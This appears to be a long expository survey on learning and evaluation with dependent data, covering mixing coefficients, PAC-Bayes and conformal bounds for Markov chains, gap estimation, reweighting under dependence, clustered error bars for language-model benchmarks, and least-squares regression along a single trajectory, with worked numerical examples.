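*Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) gives an example that shows why k = 1 is not enough. A chain moves from state 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and from 3 it stays or returns to 1 with equal probability. The chain mixes quickly, but combining one step back with one step forward gives a chain whose gap is zero. One step back from state 2 always leads to state 1, and one step forward from there always leads to state 2, so the combined chain never leaves state 2. With two steps each way the gap is 0.59, and γ_ps is half of that, about 0.295.

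For a reversible chain, the maximum is at k = 1, and γ_ps = 1 − λ², where λ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than 1. The repeating chain and the Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9 therefore both have γ_ps = 0.19.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to learners that choose a probability distribution Q over predictors instead of a single predictor. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes another distribution Q_0, the prior. The bound then holds simultaneously for every Q, with a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q_0). The bound remains valid even if the prior is wrong, but a poor prior makes the penalty large.

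Karagulyan and Alquier assume that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain with γ_ps > 0, that each label depends only on its own input, and that losses lie between 0 and c. Choose a tuning constant τ between 0 and n/10 in advance. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + 2τc² (1 + 1/(nγ_ps)) / (n − 10τ) + ( KL(Q‖Q_0) + ln(1/δ) ) / (τγ_ps).

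The gap matters mainly in the last term, where it divides the penalty for choosing Q. It also appears in the term 1/(nγ_ps), which is negligible unless the chain mixes extremely slowly.

The proof starts from an inequality of Paulin's for one fixed predictor whose loss has variance V. For 0 < s < γ_ps/10,

E[ exp( sn(R(h) − r(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( 2s²(n + 1/γ_ps)V / (γ_ps − 10s) ).

Dividing by the right-hand side gives a quantity with mean at most 1 for each predictor, and so also on average over the prior. By Markov's inequality, this prior average exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. In place of the union bound, PAC-Bayes proofs use the fact that, for any function g of the predictor and any Q,

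E_Q[g(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖Q_0) + ln E_{Q_0}[ exp(g(h)) ].

The theorem follows if we take g to be the logarithm of that quantity, set s = τγ_ps/n, and bound V above by c².

If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/Q_0(h)). With a uniform prior over a finite class, this is ln|H|, the same term as in the union bound. For 100 predictors on the repeating chain, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the best tuning constant is τ = 309 and the penalty is about 0.22. That corresponds to 79 independent examples, compared with 52 for the block bound and 526 for the spectral bound. An uneven prior lowers the penalty for some predictors and raises it for others. If one predictor gets half the prior weight and τ is 238, its penalty drops to 0.14, while the penalty for each of the other 99 rises to 0.25.

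Two constants account for most of the gap between the theorem's penalty and the spectral bound's. The theorem replaces V with c² = 1, but V is at most 1/4 here. With 1/4, the same proof gives a penalty of 0.13, or 227 independent examples. The term −10τ accounts for nearly all the remaining difference. Removing it as well would lower the penalty to 0.089, close to the spectral bound's 0.085. This term matters less in longer series. With a million rows, the theorem as stated gives a penalty of 0.018, lower than the 0.033 from blocks.

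Karagulyan and Alquier's effective sample size, nγ_ps, is 1,900 here. This can't be the number of independent examples in the sense of a PAC guarantee, because the chain produces only about 1,000 distinct examples. For slow reversible chains, 1 − λ² is nearly twice 1 − λ, so nγ_ps is about twice the number of fresh draws in a comparable repeating chain.

### Estimating the gap by counting transitions

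To estimate γ_ps on a finite state space, one counts how often each state follows each other state, turns the counts into an estimated transition matrix, computes its time reversal, and evaluates the formula for γ_ps with k from 1 to some limit K. No gap exceeds 1, so each omitted term is at most 1/K.

The harder part is to say how far the estimate can be from the truth. Let π_min be the stationary probability of the rarest state and d the number of states. Karagulyan and Alquier adapt a result of Wolfer and Kontorovich to show that the relative error exceeds κ with probability at most

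C d / (κ γ_ps √π_min) × exp( −nκ² γ_ps² π_min min(γ_ps, 1/C(P)) ),

where C is an unspecified constant and C(P) is 1 for uniform π and larger for uneven π. Everything depends on nπ_min, the expected number of visits to the rarest state. Suppose the repeating chain draws from 100 equally likely examples. Even with C = 1, this limit for a relative error of 50% falls below 0.05 only after about 715,000 rows.

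The formula also contains γ_ps and π_min, the unknowns it was meant to deal with. A user can therefore compute the penalty in the resulting PAC-Bayes bound from the data, but not the probability with which the bound holds. To make both computable, the user can take the lower end of a confidence interval for γ_ps that depends only on the data, such as those Wolfer and Kontorovich construct. For a reversible chain, the user can also substitute an upper confidence limit on λ directly into the spectral bound and add the two failure probabilities. If the estimate of λ is good, this gives a smaller penalty than the PAC-Bayes theorem.

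### The simulations

Karagulyan and Alquier tested the estimator on chains with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states and with 10 to 10,000 rows. The task was to predict a binary label with one of d threshold rules. They built each chain as a mixture that gave weight t to a slow chain and weight 1 − t to independent draws from the same stationary distribution, and varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The slow chain leaves two of its states with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 per step, and jumps uniformly from all the others.

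With 20 states, the estimates of γ_ps were poor for very short series and good for long ones. They were also more accurate for fast chains. In short series, the bound with the estimated gap differed visibly from the bound with the true gap, but both were too large to be useful. In longer series, the two bounds were nearly identical except when t was close to 1. In a further 100 runs with 100 states and 1,000 rows, γ_ps was again harder to estimate for slow chains.

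These results show how accurate the estimate is but don't test the guarantee. The simulations inflate the bound to allow for estimation error, using κ = 0.1/n^(1/3), which is 0.0046 at 10,000 rows. They plot a simplified bound for finite classes, which requires n to exceed roughly 50(1 + κ) ln(|H|/δ)/(κ²γ_ps). At that κ, this is more than three million rows even in the easiest case. The plotted curves are therefore lower than the penalties the theory supports. On the repeating chain, for example, the simplified formula would give 0.18 instead of 0.22.

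The simulation design also favours the estimator. With 20 states, the stickiest state has 89% of the stationary probability and each of the 16 rarest has 1/1,120, so a series of 1,000 rows visits each of those rare states less than once on average. The estimator adds 1 to every transition count, which amounts to assuming that the chain moves from an unvisited state to a uniformly random one. When t is close to 1, the rare states in these simulations behave almost exactly this way. A rare state in which the chain gets stuck would be a harder test.

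### When the form of the process is known

Estimation is much easier if the process is known to belong to a particular family. For example, if the process is a repeating chain with continuous π, the share of rows that repeat the previous row is an estimate of λ. If 90% of 10,000 rows do so, λ is below 0.907 with about 99% confidence. Using 0.907 in the spectral bound and reserving 0.01 of δ for the estimate raises ε only from 0.085 to 0.090.

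Karagulyan and Alquier work out the Gaussian autoregression with noise of variance 1. Its stationary variance is 1/(1 − a²), which equals 1/γ_ps, so the inverse of the average squared value estimates the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error is at most

(24/γ_ps^(3/2)) sqrt( (9 + 4 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

For a = 0.9, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows an error of about 1,300%, although the typical error is about 4%. The bound falls to 50% only at about seven million rows. The method also relies on the assumed noise variance. If the true variance were 0.5, the estimated gap would be twice the true gap.

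### How many rows the estimators need

Hsu and colleagues were the first to give a confidence interval for the mixing time of a finite reversible chain using only one observed path. When the gap γ is small, even a small absolute error is a large percentage error. They therefore apply the estimator to every a-th row, which raises the gap from γ to 1 − (1 − γ)^a. They double a until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, then convert the result back to an estimate of γ. In the repeating chain this should happen at a = 4, where the gap is 0.34. Overestimating that gap by 0.05 makes the final estimate of γ 18% too high, whereas the same error at a = 1 would make it 50% too high.

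The conversion formula fails for non-reversible chains, and the 2019 paper by Wolfer and Kontorovich had a worse dependence on the gap. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) recovered the better rate for estimates that are correct up to a constant factor. In its proof, the estimated gap is at most 1.5 times too high and at most 5.3 times too low. Only an overestimate can invalidate a PAC bound, so dividing the estimate by 1.5 is enough.

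| Work | Quantity | Rows needed for relative error κ, without constants and logarithms | Interval from the data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Absolute spectral gap γ, reversible chains | 1/(π_min γ κ²) | Yes |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) | γ_ps | 1/(π_min γ_ps³ κ²) | Yes |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022) | γ_ps up to a constant factor | 1/(π_min γ_ps) | Yes, narrower |

On a repeating chain with 1,000 equally likely examples, the first formula gives 10,000 rows for a constant relative error, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can do much better in general. Hsu and colleagues prove that some reversible chains with d states require on the order of d ln(d)/γ rows, or about ln(d)/γ visits per state on average.

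Intervals computed from the data alone are much wider than these rates suggest. For 100 equally likely states and γ_ps = 0.19, an approximate formula in the 2019 paper gives an error limit of 0.1 only after about two trillion rows, ignoring constants.

Even an exact value of γ_ps leaves a range of possible mixing times, as with the ordinary spectral gap. The range widens with the number of states, and *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) notes that it cannot be eliminated in general. The PAC-Bayes bound avoids the problem because it uses γ_ps directly.

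### Estimating β(k) directly

The block bound needs β(a), so McDonald and colleagues estimate it. They build one histogram for stretches of consecutive observations and another for pairs of such stretches separated by a gap. They estimate β at that gap as half the total absolute difference between the second histogram and the product of the first with itself. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the series grows. But their bound on the error for a finite series includes the term 4(µ − 1)β(m), where µ is again the number of blocks and m their length, so using this bound to judge the estimate's accuracy requires the unknown coefficients.

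Khaleghi and Lugosi, in *Inferring the mixing properties of a stationary ergodic process*, report that they could not verify some of the main claims of McDonald and colleagues. Their own estimators rely on much weaker assumptions. For any stationary ergodic process, they estimate the sum of all α(k) or all β(k), and the estimate goes to infinity if the sum is infinite. No rate of convergence exists in this general setting, so there are no confidence intervals. They leave estimating φ(k) as an open problem, because it involves conditioning on events that may be arbitrarily rare.

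For geometrically ergodic Markov chains, Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2026), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, obtain convergence rates for estimates of the mixing coefficients β(k). On a finite state space the expected error is of order ln(n)/√n, and for real-valued chains the rate depends on how smooth the densities are. They also give bounds that hold with high probability. The user must supply constants η and g for which β(k) ≤ η exp(−gk), so the method refines a known limit on the mixing rate instead of replacing it. The bounds have such large constants that guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 76 million rows, even for a repeating chain with only two equally likely states and with the true decay rate supplied. In their simulations, an estimator designed for autoregressive processes stayed biased when the data came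 from another model, but theirs did not.

A direct estimate is least useful at the long gaps that the block bound needs. On the repeating chain with 81-row blocks, β(81) is about 0.0002. Sampling error is of order 1/√n, so distinguishing this from zero takes about 25 million rows, while the bound is meant for 10,000. One therefore has to measure dependence at short gaps and extrapolate to long ones. For a Markov chain, the mixing time justifies this because every additional t_mix steps at least halve the upper limit on the distance from π.

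No such rule holds for β(k), as Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, stress. The average mixing time is the first k at which β(k) falls to a chosen level ξ. Wolfer and Alquier had shown that, for uniformly ergodic chains, a number of rows of order

t_mix/(ξκ)² × max( J, ln(t_mix/δ) )

is enough, up to logarithms, to find it within a relative tolerance κ on the level ξ. Here J measures how many pairs of states the chain effectively uses, up to d² for d states.

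Judd and Esposito prove that much of this data requirement is unavoidable. In one of their constructions, the state is a list of k signs. At each step the chain removes the oldest sign, multiplies it by the result of a slightly biased coin toss and adds the product at the other end. Until step k, part of the starting list remains and β is at least 1/2. At step k, β depends only on the bias. Two nearly equal biases can put β(k) on opposite sides of the tolerance band, and each row reveals only one toss, so telling them apart takes on the order of k/(ξκ)² rows. The constant in this lower bound is about 10^(−17), so the bound describes how the required number of rows grows but rules out nothing at ordinary sample sizes. A second construction shows that J is also necessary, up to a logarithm, but only for one value of ξ and for κ below about one in a million.

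### Regions the chain has not visited

A chain that has not yet reached a slow region looks as if it mixes fast. Suppose a chain has two separate regions, each with half the stationary probability, and switches between them with probability 1/100,000 at every step. Within each region, the data behave like the repeating chain. A stationary series of 10,000 rows lies entirely in the first region with probability 0.45, and it then looks exactly like repeating-chain data with a gap of 0.1, although the true gap is 0.00002. On such a series, a predictor that is always right in the first region and always wrong in the second has a measured error of 0 and a true error of 0.5.

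Hsu and colleagues prove a version of this for two-state chains. They fix a p below 1/4 and consider any estimator of the gap that uses at most 1/(4p) rows. For some two-state chain with π_min at least p and a gap of at least 1/2, the estimate is off by 1/8 or more with probability at least 3/8. With 10,000 rows, a state of probability 1/40,000 is enough to cause this error.

The data-based intervals remain valid in such cases because they assume a complete list of states. An unvisited state on the list has a count of zero, which makes the interval too wide to be informative. On an infinite state space, some states always remain unvisited and π_min is zero. Wolfer and Kontorovich argue that estimation with guarantees is then impossible without further assumptions, even for countably many states. The consistency result of Khaleghi and Lugosi does not contradict this, because their estimates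 would eventually reflect the second region, but nobody can tell from the first 10,000 rows whether they do yet.

Hsu and colleagues note that the problem becomes much easier if one can restart the chain from any chosen state. Users of Monte Carlo simulations can do this, but someone with a single recorded history has to assume there are no hidden slow regions.

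## Testing a fixed model on correlated data

When the data are used only to test a fixed model, we don't need a union bound because we aren't choosing among predictors. We need only an interval for one error rate, and simulations can measure how often such an interval contains the true value. On the repeating chain, treating the 10,000 rows as independent makes a nominal 95% interval too narrow by a factor of √19, so it contains the true error rate only about 35% of the time. Using 526 as the sample size raises this to about 95%.

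### Reweighting the test data

Test data often come from a different place or period than the data the model will run on. For example, we may have weather data and ozone readings (the labels) from one group of stations but only weather data from another. Kernel mean matching weights the labelled examples so that they resemble the unlabelled ones, and then averages the model's losses with these weights. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, to turn each input into a list of features. It then chooses weights between 0 and a limit B that bring the average features of the two groups as close together as possible. The method assumes that a given input has the same distribution of labels in both groups.

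The standard guarantee for this method, from 2012, required independent examples. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, extend it to stationary series whose β(k) decays exponentially. Let m(x) be the expected loss at input x, and let ‖m‖ measure the complexity of this function. For n labelled and n′ unlabelled rows, and losses between 0 and 1, the estimated error differs from the true one by at most

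B sqrt( ln(6/δ)/(2n) ) + B sqrt( ln(6/δ)/(2n_eff) ) + K‖m‖ ( B/√n_b + 1/√n′_b )

with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is large enough for the mixing rate.

The term with n covers label noise, the part of each loss that the input does not explain. Zaytsev and colleagues assume this noise is independent across rows given the inputs, so it averages out over all n rows even if the inputs change slowly. The assumption fails on the repeating chain, where each label repeats along with its input.

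The n_eff term accounts for sampling error, which remains even with ideal weights because a slowly moving series visits some kinds of input too often and others too rarely. This n_eff comes from the Bernstein inequality of Merlevède and colleagues.

The term with K covers the mismatch between the computed weights and the ideal ones. The ideal weights are among those the method could have chosen, so the computed weights match the features at least as well. It is therefore enough to bound the mismatch that the ideal weights leave, and the block argument does this with

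n_b = n / ( ln n + ln(6/δ) ),

and n′_b defined in the same way from n′. For 96 rows and δ = 0.05, n_b is about 10 for every mixing rate, because the rate enters only through the constant K.

The bound is far too loose for practical use. In simulations with B = 15 and 96 rows, the sampling term alone allowed an error of about 5 in a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

### Why smooth losses have a smaller n_eff

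For usable intervals, Zaytsev and colleagues replace the theoretical n_eff with one that they can compute. They model the expected loss as a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with length-scale h. Such a function barely changes between inputs much closer together than h, and its values at inputs much farther apart are almost unrelated. Suppose that the inputs have d Gaussian coordinates, each with standard deviation σ and autocorrelation r_k, and let c = 2σ²/h². The autocorrelation of the loss is then

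ρ_k = [ (1 + c(1 − r_k))^(−d/2) − (1 + c)^(−d/2) ] / [ 1 − (1 + c)^(−d/2) ],

and the variance formula for an autocorrelated series turns it into n_eff.

Inputs that are close in time are usually close in value. A smooth loss is nearly the same at two such inputs, so the second row adds little information, while a rough loss can differ a lot between them. In the Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9, the formula gives 10,000 rows an effective sample size of about 530 if h is ten times σ, 810 if h equals σ, and 4,200 if h is a tenth of σ. The drawback of a rougher loss is that it increases ‖m‖ and with it the matching term.

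The formula requires inputs that change gradually. In the repeating chain, each input either repeats the previous one or jumps to an unrelated value, so n_eff is 526 for every loss. If those inputs were Gaussian, the formula would wrongly give 4,200 for the roughest of the three losses.

The 95% interval is the reweighted estimate plus or minus 1.96 sqrt(V/n_eff), where V is the variance of the weighted deviations from the estimate. The interval treats the weights as fixed and leaves out the matching error, so it has no PAC guarantee and must be tested empirically.

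### Measured coverage

The main simulation had 300 trials with 96 labelled and 96 unlabelled rows. Zaytsev and colleagues shifted the mean input by 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups and set r_k = exp(−k²/18). Judging by the interval widths, the autocorrelation of the inputs gave an effective sample size of about 13 for the 96 rows, and the Gaussian-process formula gave about 20. The formula had an advantage because its length-scale came from a separate pool of 2,500 labelled observations.

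They then tested the intervals on fine-particle pollution in Beijing, ozone in the United States, and temperatures from weather stations in an archive of the US agency NOAA. Each time, they trained a random forest on other data, froze it, and drew 250 windows of consecutive observations. They applied the Beijing model to a later period and the other two models to other stations. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the average response and the model's average squared error in the new setting.

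| Data | Quantity | Rows | Coverage with n | Coverage with n_eff of the inputs | Coverage with Gaussian-process n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Response | 96 | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation | Squared error | 96 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Beijing particles | Response | 128 | 84.8% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Beijing particles | Squared error | 128 | 90.0% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| US ozone | Response | 256 | 58.0% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
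| US ozone | Squared error | 256 | 74.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% |
| Weather stations | Response | 256 | 77.2% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Weather stations | Squared error | 256 | 50.4% | 88.4% | 71.2% |

The correction raised coverage in every row. In the simulation, it made the interval for the average response too wide, more than doubling its width when coverage was already 91.7%. One likely reason is that the computed weights cancel part of the sampling error, and the interval calculation doesn't account for this because it treats the weights as fixed. The average error was 0.020 with these weights and 0.033 with the true density ratio. For the squared error, coverage with the Gaussian-process n_eff rose from 85.0% at 32 rows to 94.3% at 48 and 99.7% at 256, while coverage with n rose from 64.7% to 91.3% over the same range.

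On the real data, the intervals still cover the true value less often than they should, especially for the model's squared error, which is what a tester usually wants to know. For ozone, the credit for roughness seems to be the problem, because the wider intervals based on the inputs alone reached 97.6% coverage. At the weather stations, even those wider intervals reached only 88.4%. Part of the error there is probably bias, which no effective sample size can correct. In separate tests on longer stretches of the weather data, reweighting did not improve the estimate of squared error, with an average miss of 0.00213 with weights and 0.00209 without.

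The reported coverage is also somewhat optimistic, because Zaytsev and colleagues tried twelve combinations of window length and B and chose the ones in the table for their coverage and interval width. They also lowered the threshold for acceptable coverage to 92%.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, just as unequal run lengths do in the repeating chain. For independent rows, the effective size is (Σw)²/Σw². Zaytsev and colleagues show that a higher value does not always mean a better estimate. They drew 256 independent rows from each of two very different versions of a California housing data set, with simulated outcomes. Weights from the true density ratio gave an effective size of 9.8, while kernel mean matching, with weights capped at 10, gave 26.3. But kernel mean matching had a larger average error, 0.126 compared with 0.101, because the cap ruled out the large weights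 needed for the correction.

### Questions that come in groups

Many test sets have no time order but contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Suppose each group has m questions, and scores within a group have correlation ρ. Each score is then correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish. It gives

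n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ),

which falls from n at ρ = 0 to the number of groups at ρ = 1.

MGSM, a test of language models, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the standard error of an Anthropic model's score was 0.86 percentage points when all the questions were treated as independent and 1.62 when the ten versions of each problem were treated as a group. The variance is therefore 3.55 times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, and the 2,500 questions are worth about 705 independent ones. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions about 588 passages are worth only about 1,030. The loss is much smaller in another reading test, RACE-H, where 3,498 questions are worth about 2,900.

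If groups differ in size, using the average size in the formula understates the loss of effective sample size. The runs of the repeating chain are groups with ρ = 1 and an average of ten rows, so the formula gives a design effect of 10, but the true value is 19. Miller's clustered standard errors avoid this problem because they add the products of deviations from the mean for all pairs of questions that share a group, so large groups count for more.

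Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes ρ = 1/3. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions then give as much precision as one answer to each of 2,500 independent questions, and more answers per question cannot raise this above 3,000. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error.

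Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated test sets with 3 to 100 questions and found that clustered intervals covered the true score too rarely on small test sets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each group had the right coverage at every size. But the comparison favoured that model, because the simulated data were generated from the same model and priors.

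Software for language-model evaluation now includes such corrections. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares several models by giving each passage its own random effect. This method assumes the same covariance within every passage, an assumption Miller's formula does not make. Other researchers use clustering only as a check on their main results. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry by language models, the large effects survived the check, but several small ones for race and age did not.

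### Conformal prediction on a Markov chain

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each new prediction instead of around the average error. The method computes a fixed model's absolute errors on n calibration examples and sorts them from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the interval extends on each side of the new prediction by the error with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. If all the examples are independent, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the interval contains the new value with probability at least 95%, however inaccurate the model is.

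For Markov chains, *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) bounds the loss of coverage by a term of order sqrt(t_mix ln(n)/n). With the paper's constants, the bound allows coverage as low as 77% on the repeating chain when n = 10,000. If we instead calibrate on every K-th row, with K of order t_mix ln n, the block argument reduces the bound to order t_mix/(n ln n). On the repeating chain, the paper's formula gives K = 109, which leaves 91 calibration rows and guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 percentage points.

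Most of this improvement comes from the proof, since the full data did not perform nearly as badly as the bound allowed. In Zheng and Proutiere's tests on simulated chains, exchange rates and electricity prices, coverage was close to the target with and without thinning. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. Deleting τ neighbouring calibration errors can shift the rank of the new error by at most τ places, so a short stretch of strong dependence matters little. For a model trained on separate data, they bound the loss of coverage without thinning by the smallest value over τ of

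τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ),

where β(τ) measures the dependence across a gap of τ omitted rows. When β decays exponentially, this is of order t_mix/n up to a logarithm. On the repeating chain it is 0.8 percentage points. They also construct stationary processes that lose nearly a quarter of what the bound allows, so no theorem based on β alone can be much better.

The conformal interval for the next row of the repeating chain has an actual coverage of 95.0%, while the interval for the average error covered the true value only 35% of the time. Conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets, so the intervals that dependence makes too wide nearly offset those it makes too narrow. The coverage of fresh examples varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, as it would with 526 independent rows. With 10,000 independent rows, the standard deviation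 would be 0.22 points. Thinning to 91 rows raises it from 0.95 to about 2.1 points, so a user with only one calibration set is better off keeping all the rows.

Bounds based on β(k) are uninformative for the process in which each value is half the previous one plus half a coin toss, because its β(k) is 1 at every lag. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, handle this process by measuring how much a change in one past random input alters the probabilities of later errors. If this influence fades fast enough, the part of the coverage error due to calibration shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). Unlike Barber and Pananjady, they require the fitted model to approach the best possible one as its training data grow, which lets them also show that the interval's length approaches the ideal length.

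## Least-squares regression along one trajectory

On the repeating chain, no learner could use more than about 1,000 examples, because each label repeated along with its input. Suppose now that the inputs still repeat but every row has its own label,

Y_t = f(X_t) + W_t,

where the noise W_t has mean zero given X_t and everything that happened earlier. A machine whose settings rarely change, but whose output varies from one reading to the next, produces data of this kind. A run of ten rows then contains one input and ten separate labels, and the average of those labels has a tenth of the noise variance of a single one.

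Least squares picks the function with the smallest mean squared error on the data. Its excess risk is the mean squared difference between the fitted function and f on a fresh input from π. In this section, n_eff is the number of independent rows that would give the same excess risk.

### Ten coefficients from 10,000 rows

Let f(x) = θ·x with d unknown coefficients, and let the noise have variance σ². Scale the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated with mean square 1. The error of the least-squares estimate is

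θ̂ − θ = ( Σ X_t X_tᵀ )^(−1) Σ W_t X_t.

The noise enters only through the second sum. For s < t, the product of W_s X_s and W_t X_t has mean zero, because W_t has mean zero given W_s, X_s and X_t. The terms W_t X_t are therefore uncorrelated however strongly the inputs depend on each other, so their effective sample size is n by the variance formula for an autocorrelated series. If the first sum is close to n times the identity matrix, the excess risk is about σ²d/n, as for independent data.

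Dependence between the inputs affects only that matrix. On the repeating chain with Gaussian inputs and d = 10, this dependence raises the excess risk about 2% above σ²d/n, so the 10,000 rows are equivalent to about 9,800 independent ones. If the noise repeated along with the inputs, the rows would be equivalent to only about 526.

Estimating more coefficients requires more distinct inputs. With d = 100, the increase is about a fifth and n_eff is about 8,300. With more than about 1,000 coefficients, there are fewer distinct inputs than unknowns, so least squares has no unique solution, although 10,000 independent rows could still determine all the coefficients. The mixing rate therefore sets a minimum amount of data, called a burn-in, and has little effect once the sample exceeds that minimum.

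### Linear systems

This effect first attracted attention in system identification, where the task is to learn how a system moves from one state to the next. In a linear system, X_{t+1} = A X_t + W_t, each state is the label for the one before it. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) showed that the error in estimating A does not grow as the system mixes more slowly. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) points out that the error even shrinks.

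The Gaussian autoregression shows why. For a long series, the least-squares estimate of its coefficient a has a standard error of about sqrt((1 − a²)/n). With n = 10,000:

| a | n_eff for the mean | n_eff for the coefficient | Standard error of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,333 | about 10,000 | 0.0087 |
| 0.9 | 526 | about 10,000 | 0.0044 |
| 0.99 | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.0014 |

A slower system moves further from its mean under the same noise, so each step gives more information about a. Independent inputs with the same spread would give the same standard error. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers a = 1, where the system is a random walk with no stationary distribution.

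*Long-Context Linear System Identification* extends the result to systems whose next state depends on the last p states. Its error bound does not contain the factor that a simple argument would introduce, which is the larger of p and 1/(1 − ρ). Here ρ measures how slowly the influence of past states fades.

### Mixing as a burn-in

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extended the idea from linear systems to general function classes. Let f̂ be the least-squares fit, and suppose that the class contains f and that no member differs from f by more than B at any input. For any r between 0 and B, their theorem bounds the expected excess risk by

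8 E[M_n] + r² + B² N_r exp( −n r^(4−2α) / (8C‖Γ‖²) ).

M_n measures how well the class can fit the noise, and N_r is the number of functions needed to approximate all those at distance r from f. The constants C and α describe the class, and ‖Γ‖ measures the dependence between the inputs. Only the last term contains ‖Γ‖, and that term shrinks exponentially with n if α = 2.

The proof starts from the difference g = f̂ − f. Since f is in the class, the fit's squared error on the data is no larger than that of f. Expanding the squares shows that the average of g(X_t)² over the rows is at most twice the average of W_t g(X_t), and hence at most the average of

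4 W_t g(X_t) − g(X_t)².

M_n is the largest value of this average over all differences g. If the functions are linear and the noise is independent of the inputs, the mean of M_n is 4σ²d/n at any mixing rate.

This bounds the difference only on the observed inputs, but the excess risk is measured on new ones. The proof therefore needs the true mean square of g to be at most eight times its mean square over the rows, for every g whose true mean square is at least r². This condition can fail only if the rows miss inputs where g is large, since an observed average that is too large does no harm. Bounds on the gap between true and measured error must control deviations that make a bad predictor look good, and in that setting the loss itself can be autocorrelated.

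The hypercontractivity condition limits that danger by requiring, for every difference g,

average of E[g(X_t)⁴] ≤ C ( average of E[g(X_t)²] )^α.

With α = 2, the condition rules out functions that are wrong only on very rare inputs. If g is 1 on a set of probability p and 0 elsewhere, the condition holds only if C ≥ 1/p. For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, C = 3 is enough. On a finite state space, C = 1/π_min works for every function. Any bounded class satisfies the condition with α = 1, but then the effect of dependence remains in the leading term of the theorem's bound.

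Paul-Marie Samson introduced the dependency matrix Γ in 2000. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. For j > i, the entry in row i and column j is sqrt(2d), where d is the largest total variation distance between the distribution of the process from time j onwards and the same distribution conditioned on an event up to time i. For a stationary Markov chain, this entry is sqrt(2φ(j − i)). The norm ‖Γ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is 1 if the inputs are independent and of order n if every input is a copy of the first.

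In the repeating chain, the entries of Γ are sqrt(2 × 0.9^k) at lag k. For long series, their sum along a row gives ‖Γ‖ ≈ 27, so ‖Γ‖² ≈ 737. A bound that divided n by ‖Γ‖² would leave 14 rows of data. In the theorem, ‖Γ‖² only increases the n needed for the last term to become negligible.

That delay is still long. With ten input coordinates that are each 1 or −1, noise of variance 1, and coefficient vectors within distance 1 of the truth, the last term falls to σ²d/n only after about 750,000 rows, whereas the exact calculation gives a loss of about 2% at 10,000 rows. The leading term, 32σ²d/n, is also loose. At n = 10,000, it equals the risk from about 310 independent rows. The theorem's contribution is the rate, which does not include the mixing time.

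Some burn-in is unavoidable even without noise. In *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) consider a chain that moves between two perpendicular inputs, one of which has stationary probability 1/κ. Until the chain visits the rare input, the data contain no information about its coefficient. The probability that the first visit takes more than n steps is roughly exp(−cn/(κ t_mix)) for a constant c, so a learner needs on the order of κ t_mix rows.

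### Slower mixing, larger classes and an experiment

For a model with a fixed number of parameters and α = 2, ‖Γ‖² can grow with n, as long as it grows more slowly than n. In a Markov chain, this holds if φ(k) falls like k^(−s) for some s above 1. Ziemann and Tu state a weaker requirement, but the entries of Γ contain square roots of φ(k), and with slower decay their sum grows too fast. For such processes, the block bound loses a power of n, while least squares still achieves the rate for independent data. Richer classes require faster mixing because N_r is larger.

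The Gaussian autoregression has φ(k) = 1 at every lag, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Ziemann and Tu replace its noise with a version cut off at a large value. The new process is bounded and, with high probability, identical to the original over the whole sample.

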